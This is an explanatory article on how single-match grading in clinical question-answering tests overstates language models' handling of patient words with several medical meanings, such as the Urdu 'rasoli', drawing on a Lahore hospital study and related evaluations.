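# How single-match scoring in clinical question answering can hide models' failure to handle polysemous medical terms

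## Patient words with several clinical meanings, and how answers about them are graded

"Rasoli" is an everyday Urdu word for a growth or tumour. Women who attend a charitable hospital in Lahore, Pakistan, use it for four conditions, according to *Between Myths and Metaphors* (Humayun, Zubair and Mustafa, 2026), a study of how patients and clinicians there talk about reproductive health. They most often mean a fibroid (a non-cancerous lump in the wall of the womb), but they can also mean a cyst (a sac of fluid, often on an ovary) or a polyp (a small outgrowth of tissue). One doctor told the researchers that some patients also use it for an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo implants outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube, where it can cause fatal bleeding.

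When a patient uses a word like "rasoli", which can mean a fibroid or an ectopic pregnancy, clinicians have to find out which she means before they can help her. Anyone who tests large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on such words has to decide in advance which answers count as right. If "fibroid" alone earns full marks, a model whose answer omits ectopic pregnancy scores as well as one whose answer includes both meanings. How often this happens depends on what counts as a separate meaning, which linguists and clinicians have reason to define differently.

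### Polysemy and the notions close to it

Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, starts from the usual definition of polysemy as a single word form with two or more related senses, such as "chicken" for the bird and for the meat. Linguists contrast it with homonymy, in which unrelated meanings share a form, such as the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. This distinction matters little to clinicians. In a medical record, "PE" can stand for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or physical examination, and a reader who picks the wrong meaning misunderstands the record whether or not the two are related. For medical purposes, a polysemous term is any word or phrase used with two or more clinically different meanings.

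The words "in use" exclude one-off inventions. In Liu's example, a speaker calls a friend swinging along the monkey bars a gibbon, which does not give "gibbon" a second sense. But the difference between a one-off invention and a sense in use is a matter of degree. Two doctors in Lahore had heard patients say "charbi" (fat) for white vaginal discharge, but their colleagues did not recognise the usage.

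Vagueness differs from polysemy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains, a vague word has borderline cases. "Bald" has one meaning, yet some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. "Heavy" is vague in this sense when a patient describes her periods, so a doctor wants to know how much she bleeds and doesn't need to choose between meanings. Humayun and colleagues use "vague" more loosely, for descriptions with too little detail, and they point out that such a description can become polysemous because it fits several conditions.

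Generality is harder to separate from polysemy, and "rasoli" is a borderline case. "Aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister, but it has a single meaning that doesn't specify the side of the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several tests for distinguishing the two. One is contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true, while "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot. Another, which goes back to Aristotle, is to look for one definition that covers every use. "Growth" covers fibroids, cysts and polyps well enough, and an ectopic pregnancy at a stretch, so a linguist could reasonably call "rasoli" a general word with one broad meaning. That English has four terms where these patients use one is weak evidence of ambiguity, since Croatian has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, and this doesn't make the English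 word "uncle" more ambiguous.

The tests do not firmly establish how linguists should classify "rasoli", but the classification would make no difference to the patient. A woman with an ectopic pregnancy needs urgent treatment, while a woman with a small fibroid may need none.

Synonymy is the reverse pattern, with many words for one condition. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, a guide to extracting data from medical records by computer, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) distinguish a term (a string of text) from the concept it stands for. "EF", "LVEF", "lv ej frac" and "ejection fraction" are four terms for one concept, a measure of how well the heart pumps, while "PE" is one term for at least five concepts. The two patterns overlap in patients' speech. The Lahore glossary lists "lothra" (lump), "boti" (small chunk of meat) and "gosht ka piece" (piece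 of meat) as words for a menstrual clot. But "gosht ka piece" can also mean tissue from a miscarriage, a polyp or a prolapsed womb, so a model with every synonym for a clot in its vocabulary could still miss a miscarriage.

Semantic drift, a change in what a word means, has narrowed several general phrases in Lahore's maternity care. "Chhota operation" (small operation) ordinarily means any minor surgery. Among obstetricians it means an episiotomy, a cut that widens the vaginal opening during birth, and "nothing else", as one doctor put it. "Bara operation" (big operation) has similarly narrowed to mean a caesarean section. Once the drift is complete, the phrase has only one correct reading on the ward, so "minor surgery" is a wrong answer for "chhota operation". Other phrases have drifted only partly and still have two meanings. Patients who ask whether the child is "normal" often want to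 know whether the birth will be vaginal, but one doctor said that it is easy early in a career to mistake this for a question about the baby's health.

Differential diagnosis is the process of listing and ruling out possible causes of a symptom. Wardrope and Reuber (2022), in *The hermeneutics of symptoms*, begin with a patient who describes a nagging, burning discomfort behind the breastbone. The clinician writes down "chest pain", which is already an interpretation, and because of it a call handler may send an ambulance or a doctor may order a heart tracing. The search for a cause, such as a heart attack, acid reflux or a strained muscle, comes after this interpretation. Unlike "chest pain", which has one meaning and many possible causes, "rasoli" has several meanings, each with its own causes and treatments.

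A clinician can often find out what a patient means by a word by asking, whereas finding a cause tends to require an examination or a test. Patients cannot always answer, however. One Lahore doctor described patients who had had a rasoli removed and did not know whether it had been in the womb or on an ovary, so staff have to look up the operation notes.

### Valid polysemy, folk polysemy and clinical relevance

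Humayun and colleagues divide polysemous terms by whether the patient's usage is medically sound. In what they call valid polysemy, a general word properly covers several conditions or procedures. For example, "paani ki thaeli" (sac of water) can mean an ovarian cyst or a hydrosalpinx, a fallopian tube swollen with fluid, and both are sacs of fluid. In what they call folk polysemy, patients apply a specific medical word to distinct conditions beyond its medical meaning. Their main example is "rasoli", whose closest literal translation is "tumour" but which patients use for anything they think of as a growth.

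This attributes the mistake to patients, but the interviews do not fully support that. A doctor in the same study said that clinicians use "rasoli" for a fibroid when they speak to less educated patients, but avoid it with educated patients, who take it to mean cancer. Doctors therefore help to keep the loose usage going. The word also has a fifth, frightening meaning beyond the four uses the researchers list.

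In grading an answer, the reason a patient chose a word matters less than how its meaning affects their care. A clinically relevant meaning is one that the patient could plausibly intend and that would change what a clinician asks, tests or advises next. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), which measures how confusing wording affects language models, has a comparable definition from outside medicine. Under its labelling instructions, a question is polysemous if an important word has several distinct senses, the nearby words leave open which one the writer intends, and the choice of sense changes the answer. The clinical definition is stricter on the last point, because an answer's wording can change while the patient's care stays the same.

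Some terms are hard to classify under these definitions. "Pishaab wali jaga" (urine area) can mean the urinary tract, taken literally, or the vagina. Humayun and colleagues classify the phrase in three ways in the same paper: as a euphemism, as folk polysemy that comes from limited knowledge of anatomy, and, in their evaluation of language models, as valid polysemy. The inconsistency is understandable, because the correct class depends on why a particular woman chose the phrase, and a listener seldom knows that. Clinical relevance is easier to establish. If the patient's pain is in the urinary tract, a clinician will suspect a urinary infection and test the urine. If it is in the vagina, the clinician will suspect a vaginal infection and want to examine her. Both meanings are plausible and lead to different next steps, so both count as clinically relevant, whatever the woman's reason for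 using the phrase.

"Taanka" (stitch) can mean surgical sutures, the insertion of a copper IUD (a contraceptive device placed in the womb) or a tubal ligation (an operation that closes the fallopian tubes). The Lahore paper treats this as valid polysemy on the ground that all three involve stitching. That is doubtful for the IUD, which clinicians normally insert without sewing, so by the paper's own standard the term looks partly like folk polysemy. The answer depends on the meaning when a woman says she got a stitch and asks whether she can still have children. If she has an IUD, she can once a clinician removes it. If she had a tubal ligation, she should regard the operation as permanent. If she means sutures after a birth, they are unlikely to affect her ability to have children.

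The English word "dizzy" is also ambiguous. According to Kaski, Herron and Nachev's *Deconstructing Dizziness* (2021), patients who say it may mean vertigo (a false sense of movement, often spinning), oscillopsia (the impression that the visible world is jumping or swaying), light-headedness, spatial disorientation or unsteadiness. They may mean several of these at once, which is a problem for any test that accepts exactly one meaning as correct. Kaski and colleagues also argue that dizziness has perceptual, motor and emotional aspects that are hard to separate. If so, some patients may have nothing more specific than "dizzy" in mind. The distinctions still matter clinically because doctors investigate spinning differently from faintness, but it is unclear how reliably patients can make them.

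### How context settles a meaning

Most polysemous words cause no trouble in conversation, because the rest of the sentence or the situation makes the meaning clear. Liu notes that a neighbouring word often does this, as in "cut the lawn", where the listener knows from "lawn" what kind of cutting to imagine. In a clinic, the situation often makes the meaning clear. "Peedan" (pains) can mean severe period pain or labour pains, but a midwife who can see that the woman is nine months pregnant knows which she means. Context can also rule out some meanings and leave others possible. A woman who says she got a stitch to avoid becoming pregnant is not talking about sutures, but she could mean either the IUD or the tubal ligation.

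People can easily misjudge how much context clarifies a word's meaning. Two of the worked examples in *What Makes a Good Query?* seem to conflict with its own conditions. The instructions class "What is the weather like in Java?" as polysemous because Java is both an island and a programming language, but the word "weather" already shows that the question is about the island. They class a question about Mercury's orbital period the same way, although "orbital period" rules out the chemical element. A request to describe the function of a cell is a better example because it could sensibly refer to either a biological cell or a prison cell.

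A face-to-face consultation also supplies context that a typed question lacks. Humayun and colleagues saw patients gesture in every consultation where they had to show where a symptom was. When one patient's gesture was unclear, the doctor told her to stand up and point again, then asked whether the place was higher or lower. The exchange took a few seconds. A model that receives only the words "I hurt in the urine area" has neither the gesture nor the patient's clarification.

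A doctor's version can differ from the patient's even when they share a room and a language. Hardy, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer*, compared video recordings of 28 British consultations with the general practitioners' notes. Patients and doctors spoke English as their main language. The notes omitted or differed from what the patient had described in 67 instances and matched it in 43. The mismatches often involved vague or figurative descriptions and broad gestures. Doctors almost always recorded "pain" but recorded "discomfort" less often. Many of the mismatches were omissions, and the researchers could not tell which mattered clinically, so the figures do not measure polysemy. They suggest, however, that the difficulty is not limited to Urdu or to patients with little schooling.

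### The case of Willie Ramirez

On 22 January 1980, eighteen-year-old Willie Ramirez developed a severe headache. He arrived at a South Florida hospital by ambulance, in a coma, with bleeding in his brain. His family thought he had food poisoning and described him as "intoxicado", which in Cuban Spanish means ill from something one ate or drank. The doctors concluded that he had taken a drug overdose, treated him for that, and did not call in a neurological specialist. After he had spent two days in intensive care, a doctor noticed signs of neurological damage, too late to prevent quadriplegia. Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* gives this account, based on research by Gail Price-Wise, who runs the Center for Cultural Competency and wrote a book about the case.

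Published versions of the story disagree about much of the detail. The version in *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* (Flores, 2006), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, differs from Price-Wise's findings on who spoke and who misunderstood.

| Detail | Flores | Working Immigrants, after Price-Wise |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the word | Ramirez, to his girlfriend; she and her mother repeated it | His mother, who told a doctor in accented English that a hamburger had "intoxicated" him |
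| What the speaker meant | Nauseated | Ill from bad food |
| Who misunderstood | Paramedics who spoke no Spanish | Hospital doctors; a Bolivian physician was present, but the Cuban meaning is unknown in Bolivia |
| Delay before the correct diagnosis | More than 36 hours | More than two days |

The accounts agree on a settlement of about $71 million but differ on who was liable. Flores reports that the hospital paid, while *Health Law* (2007), an article in the AMA Journal of Ethics, reports that Ramirez also sued the paramedics, the emergency department and the attending physicians.

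How far the word itself caused the error is also open to argument. Canopy's *intoxicado what can happen with the misinterpretation of a single word* quotes Price-Wise as attributing the misdiagnosis to a physical examination that at first pointed to an overdose and to complete confusion about the medical history, with "intoxicado" central to that confusion. The subtitle of her book, which Paradigm Education gives in full, includes prejudice as well as mistranslation. By the mother's account, she also told the doctor that her son had taken no alcohol or drugs. If she did, the doctor had context that should have made the meaning clear.

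Translation is part of the problem, because "intoxicado" and "intoxicated" look alike but differ in meaning. However, a medical interpreter quoted in NPR's *In the hospital, a bad translation can destroy a life* (2014) explains that the Spanish word covers anything a person has swallowed that made him sick, whether food or a drug. On that explanation, the family could have meant an overdose, and the doctors' mistake was to look no further. The family's reading was also wrong, because Ramirez did not have food poisoning. A perfect translation would have weakened the case for an overdose and given the doctors a reason to keep looking, but it would not have produced the diagnosis. Price-Wise reports an assertion made during the lawsuit that Ramirez could have walked out of the hospital if the doctors had called a neurosurgeon earlier.

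### The parts of a clinical question-answering test

Researchers test language models on medical questions by giving them a prompt and grading the answer. The prompt is the text that the model receives. It might be a patient's sentence, such as "I have a rasoli, what should I do?", with an instruction to reply as a gynaecologist would. The answer can be a letter in a multiple-choice test, a single medical term or several paragraphs of advice.

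A grader then compares the answer with an answer key, the meanings or statements that the test's designers accept. In a multiple-choice test, the key is a letter. For free text, it may be a rubric, a set of written criteria, often with points attached. A rubric for the "rasoli" question might award one point each for mentioning fibroids, mentioning ectopic pregnancy and advising an ultrasound scan.

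Grading depends heavily on what the people who write the answer key know. Patterson and colleagues advise that human reviewers for systems that extract facts from medical records should work from exactly the material the system will see, because otherwise the standard includes knowledge the system could not have. The same applies to questions in patients' own words. Someone who has read the patient's scan report knows that her rasoli is a cyst, but a model given only her sentence cannot know this. If the designer still accepts only "cyst", the result is a one-meaning key, which counts every other reading as wrong, including those a careful doctor would have raised.

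The grader may be a person, often a clinician, or another language model, which can mark thousands of answers quickly. To mark consistently, either needs a key that specifies which meanings to accept. Without one, two gynaecologists who understand "urine area" differently will give the same answer different marks.

In the simplest tests, each answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model's score is the average over all prompts. A model with 80 right answers out of 100 scores 0.80. Every prompt counts equally, so missing an ectopic pregnancy lowers the score by the same amount as missing a euphemism for breastfeeding.

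Single-match scoring gives full credit to an answer that matches any one plausible meaning. Humayun and colleagues describe their own scoring this way. A reply that tells the woman she has a fibroid earns the same mark as one that names all four conditions and explains which symptoms mean she should go to hospital tonight.

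## The Lahore study of reproductive-health language

Pakistan recorded 11,000 maternal deaths in 2023, and doctors could have prevented most of them. Humayun and colleagues, who work at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, think language models could help by screening patients early and identifying high-risk pregnancies. A model can do this only if it understands how patients talk, so the researchers collected the phrases that women at one charitable hospital use about pregnancy, periods and sex, and tested five models on them. They posted the study on 31 October 2025 as a submission to CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction.

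### Fieldwork in the hospital

Humayun and colleagues observed 40 consultations and held 22 interviews, with ten patients, ten doctors and two nurses. They also ran five focus groups, four with a total of ten doctors and one with four patients. Two women from the team conducted all the interviews in Urdu. The researchers recruited whoever was available, so the sample is not statistically representative even of this hospital.

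The researchers had planned to rely more on patients. In a pilot, they asked women to tell the story of a pregnancy, asked them directly which words they used, and gave them imaginary situations, such as a friend who thinks she is pregnant. One patient answered that she had no friends because her in-laws did not let her make any, and the team dropped the imaginary situations. The other two approaches worked little better, because patients could rarely recall particular phrases when asked. The researchers then cut back on patient interviews and turned to observation and to clinicians, who could draw on years of consultations.

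As a result, many meanings in the study's glossary come from clinicians' memories, and clinicians may remember confusing cases better than routine ones. The researchers did not count how often patients used a word in each sense. They report that "rasoli" most often means a fibroid, but their data cannot show whether it means an ectopic pregnancy for one patient in twenty or one in a thousand.

The researchers sorted the phrases by subject (symptoms, conditions, procedures, processes and body parts) and by type of expression (colloquialisms, euphemisms, figurative descriptions, myths and gestures). The later test of the models left out gestures because it used typed prompts.

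The team also compared everyday speech with formal medical Urdu. The instructions on a commonly prescribed vaginal cream use "andaam nehaani" (hidden body part) for the vagina. None of the 15 gynaecologists the researchers asked recognised the phrase. Patients and doctors say "mahwari key raastay" (menstrual pathway) instead. A model trained on medical Urdu from textbooks and packaging could therefore learn many terms that nobody in the clinic uses.

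### The prompts and the models

The fieldwork produced 80 terms, from which the researchers wrote 71 prompts. Well-established words such as "bachadani" (child-container, the womb) appeared only in prompts for other terms. Each prompt contained a sentence from a patient's point of view in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in Latin letters. Most Pakistanis prefer to type Urdu this way.

The prompt described the model's role and then gave the patient's sentence. The model was to act as a gynaecologist at a public hospital in Pakistan, most of whose patients were poor and had very little schooling. It was to be respectful, use simple Roman Urdu, avoid English words and technical terms, and keep its replies short but complete.

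After the sentence, the researchers instructed the model to answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that a computer can read easily. The first field, "medical_term", was for the clinical term in English, and the second was for an empathetic reply to the patient in Roman Urdu. They allowed no text outside these fields. The model answered once, with no follow-up message from the imaginary patient.

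The five models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Gemma 3 from Google and LLaMA 3.2 from Meta. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o run only on their companies' services, while anyone can download the other three. The researchers mention prompts "with and without context" in their overview of the method, but they do not report separate results for the two, so the study does not show how much context would have helped.

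### Two rounds of marking

The researchers first marked all five models' answers right or wrong against what they had learned in the hospital. They then chose the three models with the most correct and coherent answers and gave those models' answers to a practising gynaecologist. For each prompt, she wrote what she thought the patient meant, whether she had met the phrase in her own work, and any synonyms she knew. She then scored each answer 0 or 1, added comments, and discussed some answers with the researchers in an interview.

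| Model | Researchers' score | Gynaecologist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 in the text, 0.80 in a caption | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.32 | – |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.16 | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o clearly did better than the downloadable models, but which of the two did best is less certain. The researchers scored them 0.01 apart, which is less than one answer out of 71, while the gynaecologist put GPT-4o ahead by about five answers. She was also more generous overall, partly because she accepted some readings that the researchers had rejected, such as low blood sugar in a newborn for "baby has sugar". The study does not report how often the two rounds of marking agreed on individual answers. Claude's average was the same in both rounds, but the marks could still differ on many answers if the differences cancel out.

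The number of prompts is also somewhat unclear. The main text gives 71, but an appendix caption refers to 95 patient expressions. Two of the reported scores are impossible with 71 prompts if each answer earns either a full mark or none. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but 57 right answers would give 0.80 and 58 would give 0.82. LLaMA 3.2 scored 0.16, but 11 right answers would give 0.15 and 12 would give 0.17. A few half marks would explain both scores. So would a total of 95 prompts, although almost any two-decimal score is possible with that many. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking of the models, but it makes it harder to work out how many answers each score represents.

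A correct answer could still be useless to the patient. GPT-OSS often used Hindi words, such as "garbhasay" for the womb, that the gynaecologist considered uncommon in Pakistan. Gemma and LLaMA sometimes switched to other scripts or produced gibberish. GPT-4o explained sterilisation as keeping eggs and sperm apart, which the gynaecologist thought too technical for most patients with little schooling. Claude described fibroids as "chhoti goli jaisi cheez" (a small pill-like thing), which sounds friendly but could leave a patient unsure what she has.

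The researchers also criticise the models for sometimes using masculine verb forms, since they were meant to play a female gynaecologist. The role description in the appendix mentions female patients but does not give the doctor's sex, so the prompt may have partly caused this error.

### Incomplete answers to polysemous terms

The gynaecologist noted a weakness that the scores had hidden, which was that an answer could be right for one meaning of a patient's phrase but miss other clinically relevant meanings. For "rasoli", the models typically discussed only fibroids and left out cysts, polyps and ectopic pregnancy. When the patient wrote "Mujhy pishab wali jaga dard hoti hai" (I hurt in the urine area), the three best models all took this to mean a urinary infection rather than a vaginal one.

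Humayun and colleagues conclude that their scores are inflated because they gave credit for a single plausible match. They describe each meaning a model ignored as "a missed clinical pathway". They also observe that the models did not ask for clarification when a phrase seemed to fit one diagnosis neatly.

How much this affected the scores depends partly on how many prompts contained a polysemous term, which the researchers do not report. Their appendix gives a rough idea. The tables that list phrases by subject contain just over 70 distinct phrases, and 13 of these have two or more medical meanings. Most of the 13 are familiar by now, such as "taanka" (stitch) and "gosht ka piece" (piece of meat), but five are new:

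| Phrase | Literal translation | Meanings in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Challa rakhwana | To have a ring placed | A copper IUD; a pessary (a device that supports a prolapsed womb) |
| Chota maheena | Small month | The first three months of pregnancy; an unusually light period |
| Shalwar bheeg gayi | My trousers got wet | Leaking urine; leaking fluid from the vagina |
| Jarasim | Germs | Sperm; an egg |
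| Paak nahi hun | I am not pure | Menstruation; vaginal discharge |

The two meanings of "shalwar bheeg gayi" can differ greatly in urgency. Many pregnant women leak a little urine, which is seldom an emergency. But if the fluid comes from the vagina, the woman's waters may have broken, and she needs a prompt examination. A model that assumed the fluid was urine could reassure a woman who should go to hospital. The researchers do not report the models' answers for this phrase.

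The appendix also leaves unclear which answers counted as right. A second set of tables, which lists phrases by manner of speaking, often gives only one meaning for a phrase that has several in the first set. For example, it translates "paani ki thaeli" (sac of water) as an ovarian cyst and does not mention a hydrosalpinx, and it translates "taanka" only as a copper IUD. A model that took "taanka" to mean surgical stitches would be right according to the first set but wrong according to the second. Humayun and colleagues do not say which tables, if any, the graders used as an answer key.

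According to the researchers, the models ignored alternative meanings in cases of both valid and folk polysemy. The evidence is weaker for valid polysemy, because the only supporting example is "urine area", which the researchers elsewhere class as folk polysemy. They give no model answers for clearer cases such as "paani ki thaeli". The same pattern may well hold for these, but readers can't check it.

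### Phrases that the models misread

Other errors lowered the scores. No model understood "bacha normal hai?" (is the child normal?) as a question about whether the birth would be vaginal. All of them also failed on "chhota operation" (episiotomy), on "chota maheena" used to mean the first three months of pregnancy, and on "athra", a supposed curse that causes repeated miscarriages and that some patients believe they can catch from a neighbour.

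These failures differ from the one with "rasoli", where a model that answers "fibroid" gives only the most common meaning but may know the others. A model that has never learned what "athra" means cannot list the right meaning, and it may not realise that it needs to ask. Better instructions might get a model to list the meanings it knows, but it has to learn or look up a word it doesn't know.

"Is the child normal?" is hard to place in either group. Its literal meaning, a question about the baby's health, is also plausible, and that answer could have earned a mark if the researchers had credited any plausible meaning. They apparently accepted only the question about delivery, because a doctor had told them that was what patients meant. "Chota maheena" raises the same problem because the appendix lists a light period among its meanings. The overall score therefore seems to combine two standards,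 with several acceptable meanings for some phrases and only one for others.

Misreading "chhota operation" can have serious consequences. Every doctor in the study said that patients include episiotomies when asked about previous operations. Before a caesarean, surgeons need to know how many scars the woman has on her womb, and anaesthetists need an accurate surgical history to judge risk and dosage. An experienced doctor asks what each operation was, but a model that recorded the patient's answer without checking could mislead the surgical team.

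### Whether the prompt encouraged a single answer

The researchers attribute the incomplete answers to the models' limited ability to interpret ambiguous language, but their prompt could also explain them. They asked for "medical_term" in the singular, so a model that entered "uterine fibroid" was following instructions. It could have entered several conditions, but the wording did not suggest this. The instruction to keep replies short also discouraged a list of four conditions, although the researchers asked for completeness in the same sentence.

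The second field, the reply to the woman, gave the models more room to address the ambiguity. They could have told her that "rasoli" has several meanings, or asked whether she might be pregnant and had any pain or bleeding. Their failure to do so is the best evidence for the researchers' view. But the study's design weakens this evidence because the English term came first in the output, and language models write in order, with each part influencing what follows. A model that had already written "uterine fibroid" was likely to continue with a reply about fibroids.

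The researchers could have helped separate the two explanations by sending the same sentences without the first field, or with a field for all plausible meanings, and counting how often the models mentioned more than one meaning. They did not run this test, nor do they print the full replies to the "rasoli" prompt. If a model called the growth a fibroid but told the woman to have an ultrasound soon, the scan could still have revealed a cyst or an ectopic pregnancy, so the advice would have been fairly safe even though the interpretation was incomplete.

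The researchers' comparison of the models with human clinicians has a similar weakness. Doctors in the consultations could ask follow-up questions, while the models had one typed sentence and one chance to answer. The gynaecologist worked from the same sentences, but the researchers asked her what she believed each patient meant, which also encourages a single interpretation. They do not publish her interpretations. If she wrote only "fibroid" for "rasoli" before she saw the models' answers, she and the models would differ less than it appears.

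The study also had only one expert grader, and doctors vary in how well they know patients' language. In one focus group, an experienced doctor said that "athra" was a common term among less educated patients, while a newer colleague had never heard of it. A second gynaecologist might have accepted different meanings and produced different scores.

If the answers to "rasoli" covered only fibroids and received full marks, the score was too high as a measure of how well they covered the term's meanings, whether the model or the prompt caused the omission. But the researchers did not re-mark the answers with credit for each meaning, so they could not say how far the scores would fall.

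The researchers recommend that medical chatbots treat misunderstanding as normal and ask clarifying questions when a patient uses a word like "rasoli". They also suggest diagrams on which a patient can mark where it hurts, since video would alarm many women. These proposals are reasonable given the fieldwork, but the study did not test them.

### Related tests on newer models

All five models were available by 2025, and their makers have since released more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the Lahore prompts on 2026 models. Several related studies show which problems may have persisted, though some also used 2025 models.

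The closest study is *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey, 2026), which covers 4,161 questions that women in poor areas of Mumbai sent to a trial chatbot, mostly in a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. Each model had to assign a question to one of 8 topics and one of 40 subtopics. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.784 on a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit for the right topic with the wrong subtopic. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Lahore study, scored 0.779. The difference is within the margin of error, so GPT-5 was not clearly better than the older model on this task.

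One of the questions was "Safaiya kaise karwate hain?", which literally asks how one gets a cleaning done but in this setting asks about an abortion. The Lahore glossary has a closely related phrase, "safayi karwai" (got it cleaned), with the same meaning. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the question correctly. The four downloadable models took it literally and chose categories such as menstrual or general health. In India, "bacha rukna" commonly means to conceive, but some models took it to mean preventing a pregnancy and so treated a couple's infertility question as one about contraception.

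These results concern only the most likely meaning of a phrase and do not show whether a model notices other meanings. Dey acknowledges that some questions fit more than one topic, but the test accepted only the closest one. The project also removed questions of fewer than three words as vague or incomplete. This made the sorting task cleaner but may have excluded some of the messages most in need of a clarifying question.

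The low scores of Gemma and LLaMA in Lahore may reflect the limits of small models more than those of downloadable models in general. In Mumbai, larger versions of both models did better than smaller ones from earlier releases. LLaMA's score rose from 0.630 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 0.742 with 70 billion. Humayun and colleagues do not give the sizes of the versions they tested in Lahore.

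*UrduMMLU* (2026) covers more recent models and far more material, testing 30 models on 26,389 multiple-choice questions in Urdu. The questions cover school and general knowledge, and each has one correct option. A high score is good evidence that a model understands standard Urdu, but it is little help in predicting how the model would respond to a patient's phrase that has four meanings and comes with no list of options.

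Newer models still have some difficulties with Urdu in longer pieces of writing. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories set in Pakistan. Native speakers found grammatical mistakes, words in foreign scripts and confused family terms. In one story, a visit to the mother's side of the family included a "dadi", or father's mother. Adeeba and colleagues suspect that the models rely on English concepts, in which "grandmother" covers either parent's mother. The stories were not about medicine, and writing a story is different from interpreting what a patient says, so the study is only indirect evidence about "rasoli". It does show that fluent Urdu can conceal errors of meaning in models newer than those tested in Lahore.

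The Latin script may also have contributed to the Lahore errors. *Script Gap* (2025) compares how models judge the urgency of real health messages in Indian languages when they are written in native script and in Latin letters. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* that *Script Gap* found Latin letters can lower F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by up to 24 points. The drop occurred even when the model had understood what the patient wanted. Humayun and colleagues used only Roman Urdu, so they cannot separate the effect of the script from that of the phrase. The script is a less convincing explanation for the errors on "rasoli", because the models recognised the word well enough to answer "fibroid".

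Jagga and colleagues work for or with Noora Health, a charity whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical messages a month from families in India. Their system first translates each message into English. A language model then matches it to a vocabulary in which clinicians have linked 745 patient phrasings to 184 symptoms, and fixed rules determine whether the symptoms indicate an emergency. The vocabulary handles synonyms well, such as "fits" and "jhatkay" for a seizure, but a word with several meanings could still be mistranslated in the first step. If the translation turned "rasoli" into "fibroid", the rules would have no basis for flagging a possible ectopic pregnancy. The clinicians could at least find the mistake afterwards, because the system records each step separately.

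One of the Lahore researchers, Maryam Mustafa, has since worked on a chatbot for Roman Urdu. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave 13 young women in Lahore a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health for two weeks. A gynaecologist prepared the information it drew on. The women sent 403 messages and often asked follow-up questions, so real users will continue a conversation if the chatbot lets them. The study examined their experience and trust but did not measure how the chatbot handled words with several meanings.

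The effect of the answer format is easier to judge from *HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on messages about periods, hormones and fertility in English, French and Arabic. Unlike the Lahore prompt, this test explicitly required models to judge whether information was missing. The researchers removed important details from some messages and checked whether a model marked them as needing clarification. Qwen3.5-9B, a small downloadable model, marked 86 per cent of the incomplete English messages, 81 per cent of the French and 89 per cent of the Arabic. It also correctly left about 86 per cent of the other English messages unmarked.

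That ability disappeared almost entirely when Albattra and colleagues trained the model further on medical questions. After training on English examples, it recognised 4 per cent of the incomplete English messages. Two later versions recognised none, although one had been trained on four times as many examples that called for clarification. The researchers tested missing details rather than ambiguous words, and they did not test Urdu. Still, their results make it less likely that the models in Lahore gave one meaning simply because language models cannot recognise uncertainty. They also show that extra medical training, which a developer might expect to help with words like "rasoli", can make a model less likely to recognise when it should ask for clarification.

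## What single-match scoring measures and what it hides

Humayun and colleagues concluded that their scores were inflated but did not estimate by how much. Their published figures allow a rough estimate, which depends on whether a fuller score would reward a model for naming every meaning of a patient's word or for naming the meaning that most patients intend. An answer can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other.

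### Three scores for the same answer

Let M be the set of clinically relevant meanings of a patient's word, and let A be the set of meanings that the model's answer addresses. A ∩ M then stands for the meanings that belong to both sets, and |M| for the number of meanings in M. With this notation, the three scores are:

- Single match = 1 if A ∩ M contains at least one meaning, and 0 if it contains none.
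- Coverage = |A ∩ M| / |M|.
- Patient-level accuracy = the sum of p(m) over every meaning m in A ∩ M, where p(m) is the share of patients who intend m when they use the word.

Patient-level accuracy assumes that each patient intends exactly one meaning, so that the shares of patients who intend each meaning add up to 1. It would work poorly for "dizzy", since a patient may use that word for several sensations at once.

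The single-match score is never lower than coverage or patient-level accuracy. All three scores are 0 if an answer addresses no relevant meaning. If it addresses at least one, single match is 1, which is the most the other two can reach. The three scores are always equal for a word with one relevant meaning, so any gap between them across a test comes from words with several relevant meanings.

M has to reflect how patients use the word, not which meanings the model can produce. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a question about *The Jungle Book* whose answer depends on which of two films the questioner means. A model with information about only the 2016 film can give only one answer, Scarlett Johansson, but the question is still ambiguous. If a test's designers built M from the meanings a model could produce, a model that could interpret "rasoli" only as a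 fibroid would get full coverage for giving that one meaning.

### The scores for "rasoli"

Nobody has measured how often patients in Lahore use "rasoli" for each condition, so the shares in this example are invented: 60 per cent of patients who say "rasoli" mean a fibroid, 25 per cent a cyst, 10 per cent a polyp and 5 per cent an ectopic pregnancy.

| Meanings in the answer | Single match | Coverage | Patient-level accuracy |
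|---|---|---|---|
| Fibroid | 100% | 25% | 60% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| Fibroid, ectopic pregnancy | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| Fibroid, cyst, polyp | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% |

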